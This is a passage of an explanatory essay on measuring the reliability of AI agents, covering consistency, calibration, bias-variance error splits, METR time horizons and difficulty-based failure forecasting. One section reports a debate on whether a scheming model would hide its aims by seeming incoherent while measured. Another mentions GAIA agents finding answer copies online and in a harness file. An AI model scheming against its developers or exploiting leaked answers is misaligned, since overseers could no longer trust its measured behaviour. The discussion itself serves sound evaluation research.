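When the harness injected faults, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, averaged over both sets of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle technical failures well, but the test was much milder than a long outage would be. The harness triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls. In the published pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of all calls would have returned an error to the agent.

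Rephrased instructions caused larger losses. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the worst-affected agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy. This agrees with the drops that Dong and colleagues found when they reworded instructions, although the rewrites here also contained typing errors and abbreviations.

The rewrites were not all equally hard. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In one rewrite, the user mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent doesn't have to work out the country or its capital. If GPT-4o made some questions easier, it may have made others harder or left out a detail, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. Someone would need to read the rewrites to find out how much.

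Rabanser and colleagues also had another language model read the τ-bench transcripts and check whether the agent had changed bookings without authorisation, charged the wrong amount, skipped an identity check or let a customer get around the airline's policies. The newest models broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. These results depend on the judgement of the model that read the transcripts. The researchers left them out of the overall score so that a good average can't hide a rare, severe failure.

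### Confidence ratings

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. On GAIA, the agent with the best overall reliability score had an accuracy of 68.5% and a calibration of 0.97. Its discrimination was 0.80, which means its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

But an agent's calibration can improve without the agent getting any better at judging whether it has succeeded. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence after every task. At an accuracy of 30%, its calibration is 0.35. If its accuracy rises to 80%, its calibration rises to 0.85, although its ratings are as uninformative as before. Something like this may have happened with the most accurate agent on the combined results. It succeeded 80.0% of the time and had a calibration of 0.80, the same as if it had reported 100% confidence on every task. Its discrimination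 was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Discrimination generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. There, the most accurate agent, at 79.2%, had the lowest discrimination of all 15, at 0.57, while the weakest agent scored 0.73. This may be because a capable agent corrects the mistakes it notices, leaving only those that are hard to notice. If so, low discrimination in a strong agent doesn't mean that it checks its work less well than a weak one, but the user still has no better idea of which answers to check.

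The agents gave the ratings after finishing, with the whole record of the task available. A manager can use them to choose which refunds to review, but they come too late to help decide whether the agent should handle the customer at all.

Some apparent overconfidence came from faulty answer keys. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. On the original set of airline tasks, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration of 0.68, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*. On the 26 tasks without known errors, its accuracy was 67.7% and its calibration was 0.81.

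### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models encourages overconfidence. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while declining to answer scores none, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will tend to get models that answer when they should admit uncertainty.

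Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then gains, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

GAIA uses the usual scoring, so a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer. Guessing probably also adds to run-to-run variation, since an agent that guesses may be right on one run and wrong on the next, while one that declines gets the same result each time. But Kalai and colleagues' argument is a better explanation of why models answer questions they are unsure of than of why an agent rates its finished work at 95 out of 100, since neither GAIA nor τ-bench adds or deducts points for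 the rating. Developers can also train models to give better ratings. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that this is why calibration has improved, but they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods private.

### Is reliability falling behind?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy have brought only small improvements in reliability. That conclusion depends partly on how they combine their measures. The dashboard's figures fit an overall score that gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and a Brier score for the confidence ratings. The consistency score averages three parts, which are outcomes, the routes the agents took, and the time and money they used. Outcome consistency therefore makes up only a ninth of the total. The steady and erratic agents from the start of this section differ by about 0.77 in outcome consistency,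 which would separate their overall scores by less than 0.09. Robustness counts for three times as much as outcome consistency, and most agents are already close to its maximum.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on the scale. The lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and an overall reliability of 0.69, and the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy differs by 58 points and reliability by only 18, but reliability started much closer to a perfect score and had less room to rise. Measured by distance from a perfect score, the error rate falls by a factor of 3.3 and the reliability shortfall by a factor of 2.4, so reliability still lags, but by much less. The separate results for discrimination and outcome consistency are better evidence of a problem than the overall score.

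Another difficulty is that there are only 26 airline tasks. Each is almost 4% of the set, and running them more often doesn't make the set more representative. If an agent solved the same 60% of them every time, the standard error of its accuracy as an estimate for similar tasks would still be nearly 10 percentage points. The study also used only one harness for each set, and a different one could change the results. On GAIA, some agents had found the answers on websites that host copies of the test, and the harness also gave them access to a file with the answers. The researchers blocked access to both for the final version.

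Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, their essay on the February results, acknowledge that a straight line through those results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect this to happen, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also consider the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. An agent that handles a thousand customers a day with 99% accuracy still makes about ten mistakes a day. For high-stakes, unsupervised work, they think accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there.

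Whether an agent should follow the same route every time depends on the job. An agent fulfilling orders might sometimes charge the customer before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards. Both routes work when nothing goes wrong, but if the agent charges first and then stops halfway, the customer could have paid for something the shop doesn't have. For a research agent, finding the same correct fact through different websites is fine, and the agent may cope better when one of the sites is down. Variety can also protect a system from opponents; the fixed Go programs lost repeatedly to the same strategy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that people may want to leave routes out of the score for some uses, but their own overall score counts differences in route as much as differences in outcome.

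Discrimination and outcome consistency did not reliably improve with accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that all kinds of unpredictability shrink together as agents become more capable. The results don't show whether more general intelligence would reduce the remaining variation, some of which comes from sampling, servers and changing web pages.

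## Random and systematic errors on longer tasks

Real models make both the repeated mistakes of the steady imaginary agent and the random mistakes of the erratic one. Researchers have recently measured what share of these mistakes is random and whether that share grows as tasks get longer.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided the errors of language models with a standard identity from statistics:

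error = bias² + variance

Bias² is the squared distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its average answer. Statisticians usually train a model many times and compare the copies, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and gave it the same question repeatedly. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

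error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Both sums run over all the questions in a test.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write A as (1, 0, 0, 0) and B as (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error of answering B is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2, and the error of answering A is zero. A model that always picks B has an error of 2. Its answers never vary, so all of that error is bias. A model that picks A and B equally often has an average error of 1. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from the correct answer. Each of its answers is also a squared distance of 0.5 from that average, so half of the error is bias and half is variance. The table adds two other cases.

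| Behaviour over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Picks A and B equally often | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Always gives A and B a 50% probability each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Picks A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last model is by far the most accurate and has the highest error-incoherence. When a question has only one tempting wrong answer, error-incoherence on that question equals the success rate. Over a whole test, it depends on how the mistakes are spread across questions. The imaginary steady agent that always fails the same 40 tasks in 100 has an error-incoherence of zero, while the erratic agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has an error-incoherence of 60%.

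Hägele and colleagues' main results use a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions. They found similar patterns with squared error.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

The experiments, run in the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The models answered difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about AI safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. They also repaired software in 500 tasks from SWE-bench, where automatic tests check the repaired code.

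The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt and took three answers with each, so the measured variation came partly from changes in the prompt and partly from random sampling. In the main experiments, they asked Claude and the two OpenAI models for the probability that each option was correct, so the answers could reflect uncertainty.

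Hägele and colleagues then sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, and the software tasks by the number of actions. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with length. But the models reason for longer on harder questions, so the rise could come from difficulty instead of length.

To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't explain this gap, but something other than length still might. Some wrong answers may need a long argument to look plausible, in which case long attempts would end in a wider range of answers even if length didn't make the model less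 steady.

A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget lets a model backtrack and correct more mistakes, but the companies don't publish how their budgets work.

The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance, the random part of the error, fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model that picks A and B equally often, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.5 to 0.125 and the total error from 1 to 0.625. Averaging would not reduce the error of the model that always picks B. It is also of little use for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment.

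### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues used the Qwen3 models to test the effect of size because these models share a design. Larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, error-incoherence fell as the models grew. On the hardest ones, bias shrank faster than variance, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, although the trend is noisy. Error-incoherence also rose on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma3 models, but not for Meta's Llama3 models.

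Faulty answer keys may explain part of the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume that every official answer is right, but Vendrow and colleagues found that faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent errors on most of the tests they checked. A good model "fails" a faulty question every time, which counts as bias. As real mistakes on easy questions disappear, faulty questions make up more of the remaining errors, and error-incoherence falls even if the model is no more consistent.

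In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias again fell faster than variance as the networks grew. But these networks used no random sampling, so the variance came from differences between 4,096 starting points, not from run-to-run variation.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines how errors build up within a single long answer. On one set of factual questions, the largest Qwen3 model deteriorated more in relative terms than the smallest but was still much more accurate throughout. For the smallest model, 63% of the claims at the start of an answer were false, and the rate rose by about 14% by the end. For the largest, 11% were false at the start, and the rate rose by about 153%. These figures imply that roughly 72%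 of the smallest model's claims were false at the end, compared with 28% of the largest model's. They support a weaker claim than the preprint's opening sentence, "Bigger language models are less reliable."

One mistake did make another more likely, and this effect grew with model size. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the model with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely. A reader who spots one false statement in a long answer from a larger model therefore has more reason to check the next one. Chakrabarti also reports that variance makes up 31% of the squared error in the model with 1.7 billion weights and 49% in the model with 14 billion. That variance concerns how a model's word probabilities differ from those of a stronger model, so the figures can't be compared with Hägele and colleagues' results.

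### Does variation reveal anything about goals?

Hägele and colleagues were also interested in what models' errors suggest about how a very capable AI might fail. Some researchers fear that such an AI would pursue a goal its developers never intended. Its errors would then be mostly bias, because it would fail in the same direction each time. If its errors were mostly variance, its failures would look more like industrial accidents. In a blog post about the results, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

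The LessWrong writer RobertM objected to this reasoning in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is above 99%, but he argued that it might still coherently pursue goals against his interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this measure. He also argued that a small network's bias shows a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

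Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the imagined model would be much safer than one with mostly systematic errors. He argued that any goal it pursued without being trained to would differ between copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for models that developers had directly trained towards a bad goal. He would expect the errors of a model that schemed against its developers to be mostly systematic, because it would consistently reach an outcome they didn't want. RobertM had taken a different view in an exchange with another commenter, writing that schemers would seem friendly but incoherent for as long as researchers were measuring them.

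RobertM's objection is strong because a model with a hidden aim has no obvious reason to get the tests' chemistry questions consistently wrong, so its mistakes on them would reveal little about that aim. Varied behaviour can also serve a single purpose. An embezzler may give a different excuse each time, and the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random. The safety questions are more relevant. On one about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. This is some evidence that no settled preference determined its answer, but it concerns what the model writes in a questionnaire, not what it would do.

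One commenter defended a limited version of the original argument. A highly competent system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it, so it would do much the same thing each time. Inconsistent failures would then be slight evidence that a system is not of this kind. But the commenter called the results extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

Sohl-Dickstein agreed that parts of the blog post were sloppy and apologised for them. The team changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the paper, and the revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. None of this affects the finding about length, which RobertM thought the paper could have reported honestly on its own.

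### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. It hires skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of the successful attempts. An agent then attempts each task six times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success at each length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would take, and agents usually finish several times faster.

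The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If λ is the failure rate per minute, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is also the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Setting S(t) to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of −ln(0.5)/λ, and setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of −ln(0.8)/λ. The failure rate cancels when one divides the second by the first:

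ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.322

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stages has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of completing all three. The model also implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

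Ord thought a constant failure rate was plausible because a long task is a series of smaller ones. If an agent must succeed at every step and rarely recovers from a mistake, each extra step multiplies its chance of success by a number below one. His curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two.

People did not fit a constant failure rate. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so at a constant rate they should have completed one in 256 of the tasks that took 12 hours, or eight half-lives. (Ord gives 6.25%, which appears to be an arithmetical slip.) They actually completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that combining results from people of different ability would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

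### Twenty-seven minutes and nearly five hours

Later models moved further from the predicted ratio. The table uses METR's figures from its older set of tasks. Ord reports the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdko, another LessWrong writer, reports those for o3 and GPT-5. The last column follows from the shape of METR's curve, in which the odds of failure rise by the same factor each time a task doubles in length.

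| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Rise in the odds of failure per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 2.0 times |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 1.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1.5 times |

If Claude Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate and a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes. The measured figure is 27 minutes, because Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and task length was a weaker predictor of its success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a set of tasks from its main analysis if, for most models, the odds of failure rise by a factor of less than 1.28 when task length doubles, because the link with length is then too weak for a time horizon to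 mean much. Opus 4.5 is above this threshold, but closer to it than the other three models.

These four models don't prove a trend. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had affected its published measurements. Over the longer period Ord discusses, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, so the gap between them was not systematically widening.

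Gus Hamilton then tested Ord's assumption. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard formula in the study of survival times:

S(t) = exp[−(λt)^κ]

When κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. When κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, with the leading models between about 0.6 and 0.9, and a κ of about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower λ, so they failed less often overall, but κ had no clear connection with model size.

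Ord accepted the correction, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. The ratio of the two horizons then becomes 0.322^(1/κ), or about 0.15 when κ is 0.6. A ratio of 0.09, as for Opus 4.5, would require a κ of about 0.48, so Ord had expected that model to resemble people more than earlier models did. But Hamilton's estimate of its κ was similar to those for other models. Ord says he is puzzled and suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy.

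### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

A falling failure rate could mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. For example, an agent that gets through the first few minutes may have understood the task and be less likely to fail later. But the rate would also fall if some tasks were harder per minute than others. The hard tasks would cause most of the early failures. Longer tasks would then add fewer failures per minute, because the agent would already be failing nearly all the hard ones.

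An invented example shows how well this could explain the gap for Opus 4.5. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, with a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Its combined 80% horizon would be about 28 minutes and its 50% horizon about 4 hours 46 minutes, which is very close to METR's figures. The low ratio comes entirely from combining two kinds of task, since the agent never becomes steadier during a task.

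On four-hour tasks, this agent would succeed 86% of the time on the easier kind and 0.4% of the time on the harder kind. A forecaster who knew only the length of a task would predict a 52% chance of success, and her average Brier score would be 0.25, no better than for predicting a coin toss. If she could tell the two kinds apart, her score would improve to about 0.07, even though the agent had not changed.

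METR's results suggest that real tasks differ in this way. A GPT-5 agent attempted each task six times. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, all six would have ended the same way on only about 3% of these tasks, rather than about two-thirds.

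These figures also allow a rough comparison with Hägele and colleagues' work. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the tasks that GPT-5 always failed contribute only bias, and those it always completed contribute nothing. Whatever its success rate on the tasks it completed only sometimes, variance can't make up more than about 17% of the total error. The true share may be somewhat higher, because six runs will miss some rare successes and failures. Even so, most of GPT-5's error on these tasks came from repeated failures on the same tasks. Hägele and colleagues' blog post describes errors on long tasks as dominated by variance, but their experiments used different models and scored software tasks by individual tests. Error-incoherence can also rise with task length in one set of tasks and still be low in another.

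Changing the tasks can also change the time horizon. When METR tested the same models on a larger set of tasks, the 50% horizon rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the shift in the overall trend to new tasks that probably differ slightly in difficulty. So a company whose work differs from these tasks can't read its own success rate from METR's curve.

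Estimates are even less certain at the success rates that many businesses need. Hamilton found that the Weibull formula and METR's own curve fitted the data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven of the 14 language models he compared. But Ord notes that the Weibull formula gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's kind of curve does. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

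### Greater capability and the forecast of success

Greater capability did make some outcomes more predictable. The table uses METR's curves for two models and assumes a forecaster knows only each task's length.

| Length of task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds | Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds | Brier penalty, 3.7 Sonnet | Brier penalty, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 85% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
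| 1 hour | 50% | 72% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 8 hours | 11% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The newer model is both better and easier to predict on tasks of an hour or less. It is also much better on eight-hour tasks, but harder to predict. Always forecasting failure on eight-hour tasks would have been right 89% of the time for the older model, but only 57% of the time for the newer one. This follows from the Brier score, under which success is hardest to forecast when its rate is 50%. If models keep improving, eight-hour tasks should become easier to predict too, and longer tasks will become the hard ones to predict.

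A larger model can make fewer random errors even when they are a larger share of its errors. In the worked example, a model's error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90% as it goes from 50% to 90% correct, but its variance falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Hägele and colleagues also report that bias and variance both drop as models get larger. A user of a larger Qwen3 model would therefore see fewer random mistakes, even on hard questions where their share is higher.

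Hamilton's finding about κ fits less well with the claim that general capability makes models predictable. If people have a lower κ because they notice and fix their mistakes, and larger models get no closer to the human value, then models have not learned this skill from scaling. But Hamilton warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the smaller models failed so often that their κ estimates are poor, and a difference in κ may only reflect the mix of tasks.

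Greater capability made success easier to forecast on short tasks but harder to forecast on long tasks. This fits the Brier arithmetic better than the claim that all kinds of unpredictability decrease together.

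## Forecasting which tasks a model will fail

The length of a task is a poor guide to whether a model will complete it. People usually judge by difficulty instead, so they expect a program that can add 50-digit numbers to add four-digit numbers too. Experiments on language models from 2020 to 2023 showed that this expectation was unreliable, but later work suggests that many failures can be predicted when difficulty is described better.

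### Errors on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM models. The questions covered addition with numbers of up to 100 digits, anagrams, the largest city near a given place, science, and practical tasks such as alphabetizing a patient's drugs. The researchers measured each question's difficulty, for example by the number of carries in a sum, then used a survey to convert these measures to a common scale, the percentage of people expected to fail. Each model received the questions in 15 different wordings.

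Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for almost every model, so a person's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to where a model would fail. But models still made errors on easy questions, except for GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions, after allowing for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" and a right one to "3913 + 92 =".

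Newer models also left fewer questions unanswered. Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question, which did little harm because anyone could see it, while later ones usually gave a plausible wrong answer instead. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an early model gets 30 questions in 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 70 right, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong. The successor is far more capable, but it gives a user who can't check the answers 28 errors instead of 20. "Less reliable" in the paper's title refers to this change and to the errors on easy questions, not to the number of correct answers, which went up.

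In a separate experiment, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct and often accepted wrong ones. These mistakes were reasonably rare only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, because those answers are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, so a specialist might have caught more of the errors.

### What people infer from a right answer

People also form expectations of a model from the answers they have already seen. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments on this by Keyon Vafa and colleagues from 2024. People tended to overestimate from earlier interactions how well a model would do, particularly with larger models and when mistakes had serious consequences. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the best model is the one whose successes people can most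 reliably predict.

A better model can serve people worse. Suppose a weak model makes so many visible mistakes that an office uses it only to check spelling, where it is right 98% of the time. The office then buys a stronger model, sees it solve a few hard problems, and gives it everything, including work on which it is right 85% of the time. The new model may well be better at every task, but a larger share of the work it does is wrong.

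Zhou and colleagues cite other research with similar findings. Nicholas Carlini found that people were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answer whether or not it was right.

These findings concern models that developers have since replaced. After the 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but they call the examples anecdotal, and such a collection doesn't show how often the models fail. In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues removed faulty questions from easy tests and found that leading models still made mistakes. This is only a partial check because it did not repeat the 2024 experiment. Vafa and colleagues' result depends on people as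 well as models, and users have had two more years to learn what models do badly. We can't assume that either finding holds for the models of 2026.

### Eighteen kinds of difficulty

A single difficulty scale doesn't show why a question is difficult. A chemistry question may need a lot of knowledge but little reasoning, while a logic puzzle may need the opposite. In the 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues therefore rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. How unusual it is matters because a model may have memorised a common question. The amount of work matters because an error is more likely in ten easy sums than in one, even though none of the ten takes more skill.

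The scales run from 0, for a question that does not need the ability at all, to "5 or more". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. The rule is meant to make a 4 in logic comparable with a 4 in biology, but the researchers did not test it on the public. A 19th number records how hard it is to get the answer by guessing, which separates multiple-choice questions from open ones.

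They took 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. GPT-4o assigned each of the 16,108 questions a level on each of 18 scales, using a written description of the scale. This produced 289,944 ratings. Five of the researchers also rated samples by hand and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would give.

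Next, they ran 15 models on all the questions. To measure one ability, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. They then fitted a falling curve, which in simplified form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

where d is the demand, s is how steeply success falls, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the chance of success is 50%. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model solves about half of the questions at level 4, not most of them. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. The 18 abilities together form the model's profile.

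### From a profile to a forecast

In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but the task demands 4 of the second and the system has only 2. The forecast is therefore failure, and the profile shows why. Comparing averages would have wrongly predicted success, because the average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25. Raising the second ability well above 4 or rewriting the task to demand only 1 of it would change the outcome, but raising the third ability would not.

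The published paper applies this to a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, which scored 90.5% on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and 13.3% on the harder version of a set of olympiad problems (OlymMATH). The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels of 2, 1 and 0, respectively, while the hard olympiad problems require levels around 4 and sometimes 5. One would therefore expect both scores from the same model, even though people who saw only one of them would disagree about whether it can reason. The model also did slightly worse on the graduate science questions in GPQA than on the easier olympiad problems, because GPQA requires more scientific knowledge, though less reasoning.

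Zhou and colleagues made the actual forecasts with a method that does not need the profile. For each model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees. A tree might check whether the logical demand is above 3 and then whether the question is multiple-choice. The program learned from each question's 19 numbers and whether the model had answered it correctly, and then output a probability of success for other questions. It did not receive the questions themselves, and it made its forecasts without running the model on those other questions.

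### Familiar questions, new tasks and new benchmarks

The researchers tested the forecaster in three increasingly difficult ways. In the easiest test, it trained on nine tenths of the questions and predicted the rest, so it had seen other questions from the same tasks. In the second test, they withheld whole tasks from training, and in the third, they withheld whole benchmarks.

They compared it with two forecasters that used only the text of the questions. One was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained to predict success. The other was a random forest that took as input the average of numerical codes for the words in the question. In the table, discrimination is again the chance that a success receives a higher forecast than a failure, and calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and the actual success rate. The figures are averages over the 15 models, and the discrimination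 figures give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions | Discrimination, demand ratings | Calibration error, demand ratings | Discrimination, trained Llama | Discrimination, word averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | About the same | – |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | Lower | Lower |

On familiar tasks, forecasts based on the demand ratings matched the trained Llama model's in discrimination and were better calibrated than those of both rivals, which had calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.04. Always forecasting a model's average success rate gives a discrimination of 0.5, the same as guessing. The ratings had their biggest advantage on new benchmarks, where both rivals' forecasts worsened much more. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training and testing the forecaster for one model took about four seconds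 on a laptop processor, compared with around 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama version.

That last comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. GPT-4o answered 98.9% of the questions correctly on a test of date arithmetic and 27.2% on a chemistry test. On an equal mix of questions from these two tests, a forecaster who knew only which test each question came from would have a discrimination of about 0.88, even though she couldn't tell which chemistry questions GPT-4o would get right. The overall figures don't separate knowing which tests are harder from predicting failures within one kind of work, and a company that uses a model for only one kind of work needs the latter.

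The choice of questions may also have made forecasting easier. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or more than one valid answer, and removed questions that GPT-4o flagged as faulty, subjective or ambiguous. They then removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. These exclusions make sense for a clean experiment, but people often ask ambiguous questions.

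A forecaster that used only how unusual a task was, how much work it took and how easy its answer was to guess still did fairly well, though these features have little to do with intellectual ability. Lucky guesses and memorised answers therefore seem to explain a good deal of the models' success on these benchmarks.

### What it is worth to know where a system fails

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans treats the decision to use AI as a problem of information. He imagines tasks laid out along a line, with the correct answers forming a jagged curve above it. The system knows the curve at scattered points and fills in the gaps as well as possible. For a standard random curve of this kind, the expected squared error at a distance x into a gap of width L is

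σ² × x(L − x) / L

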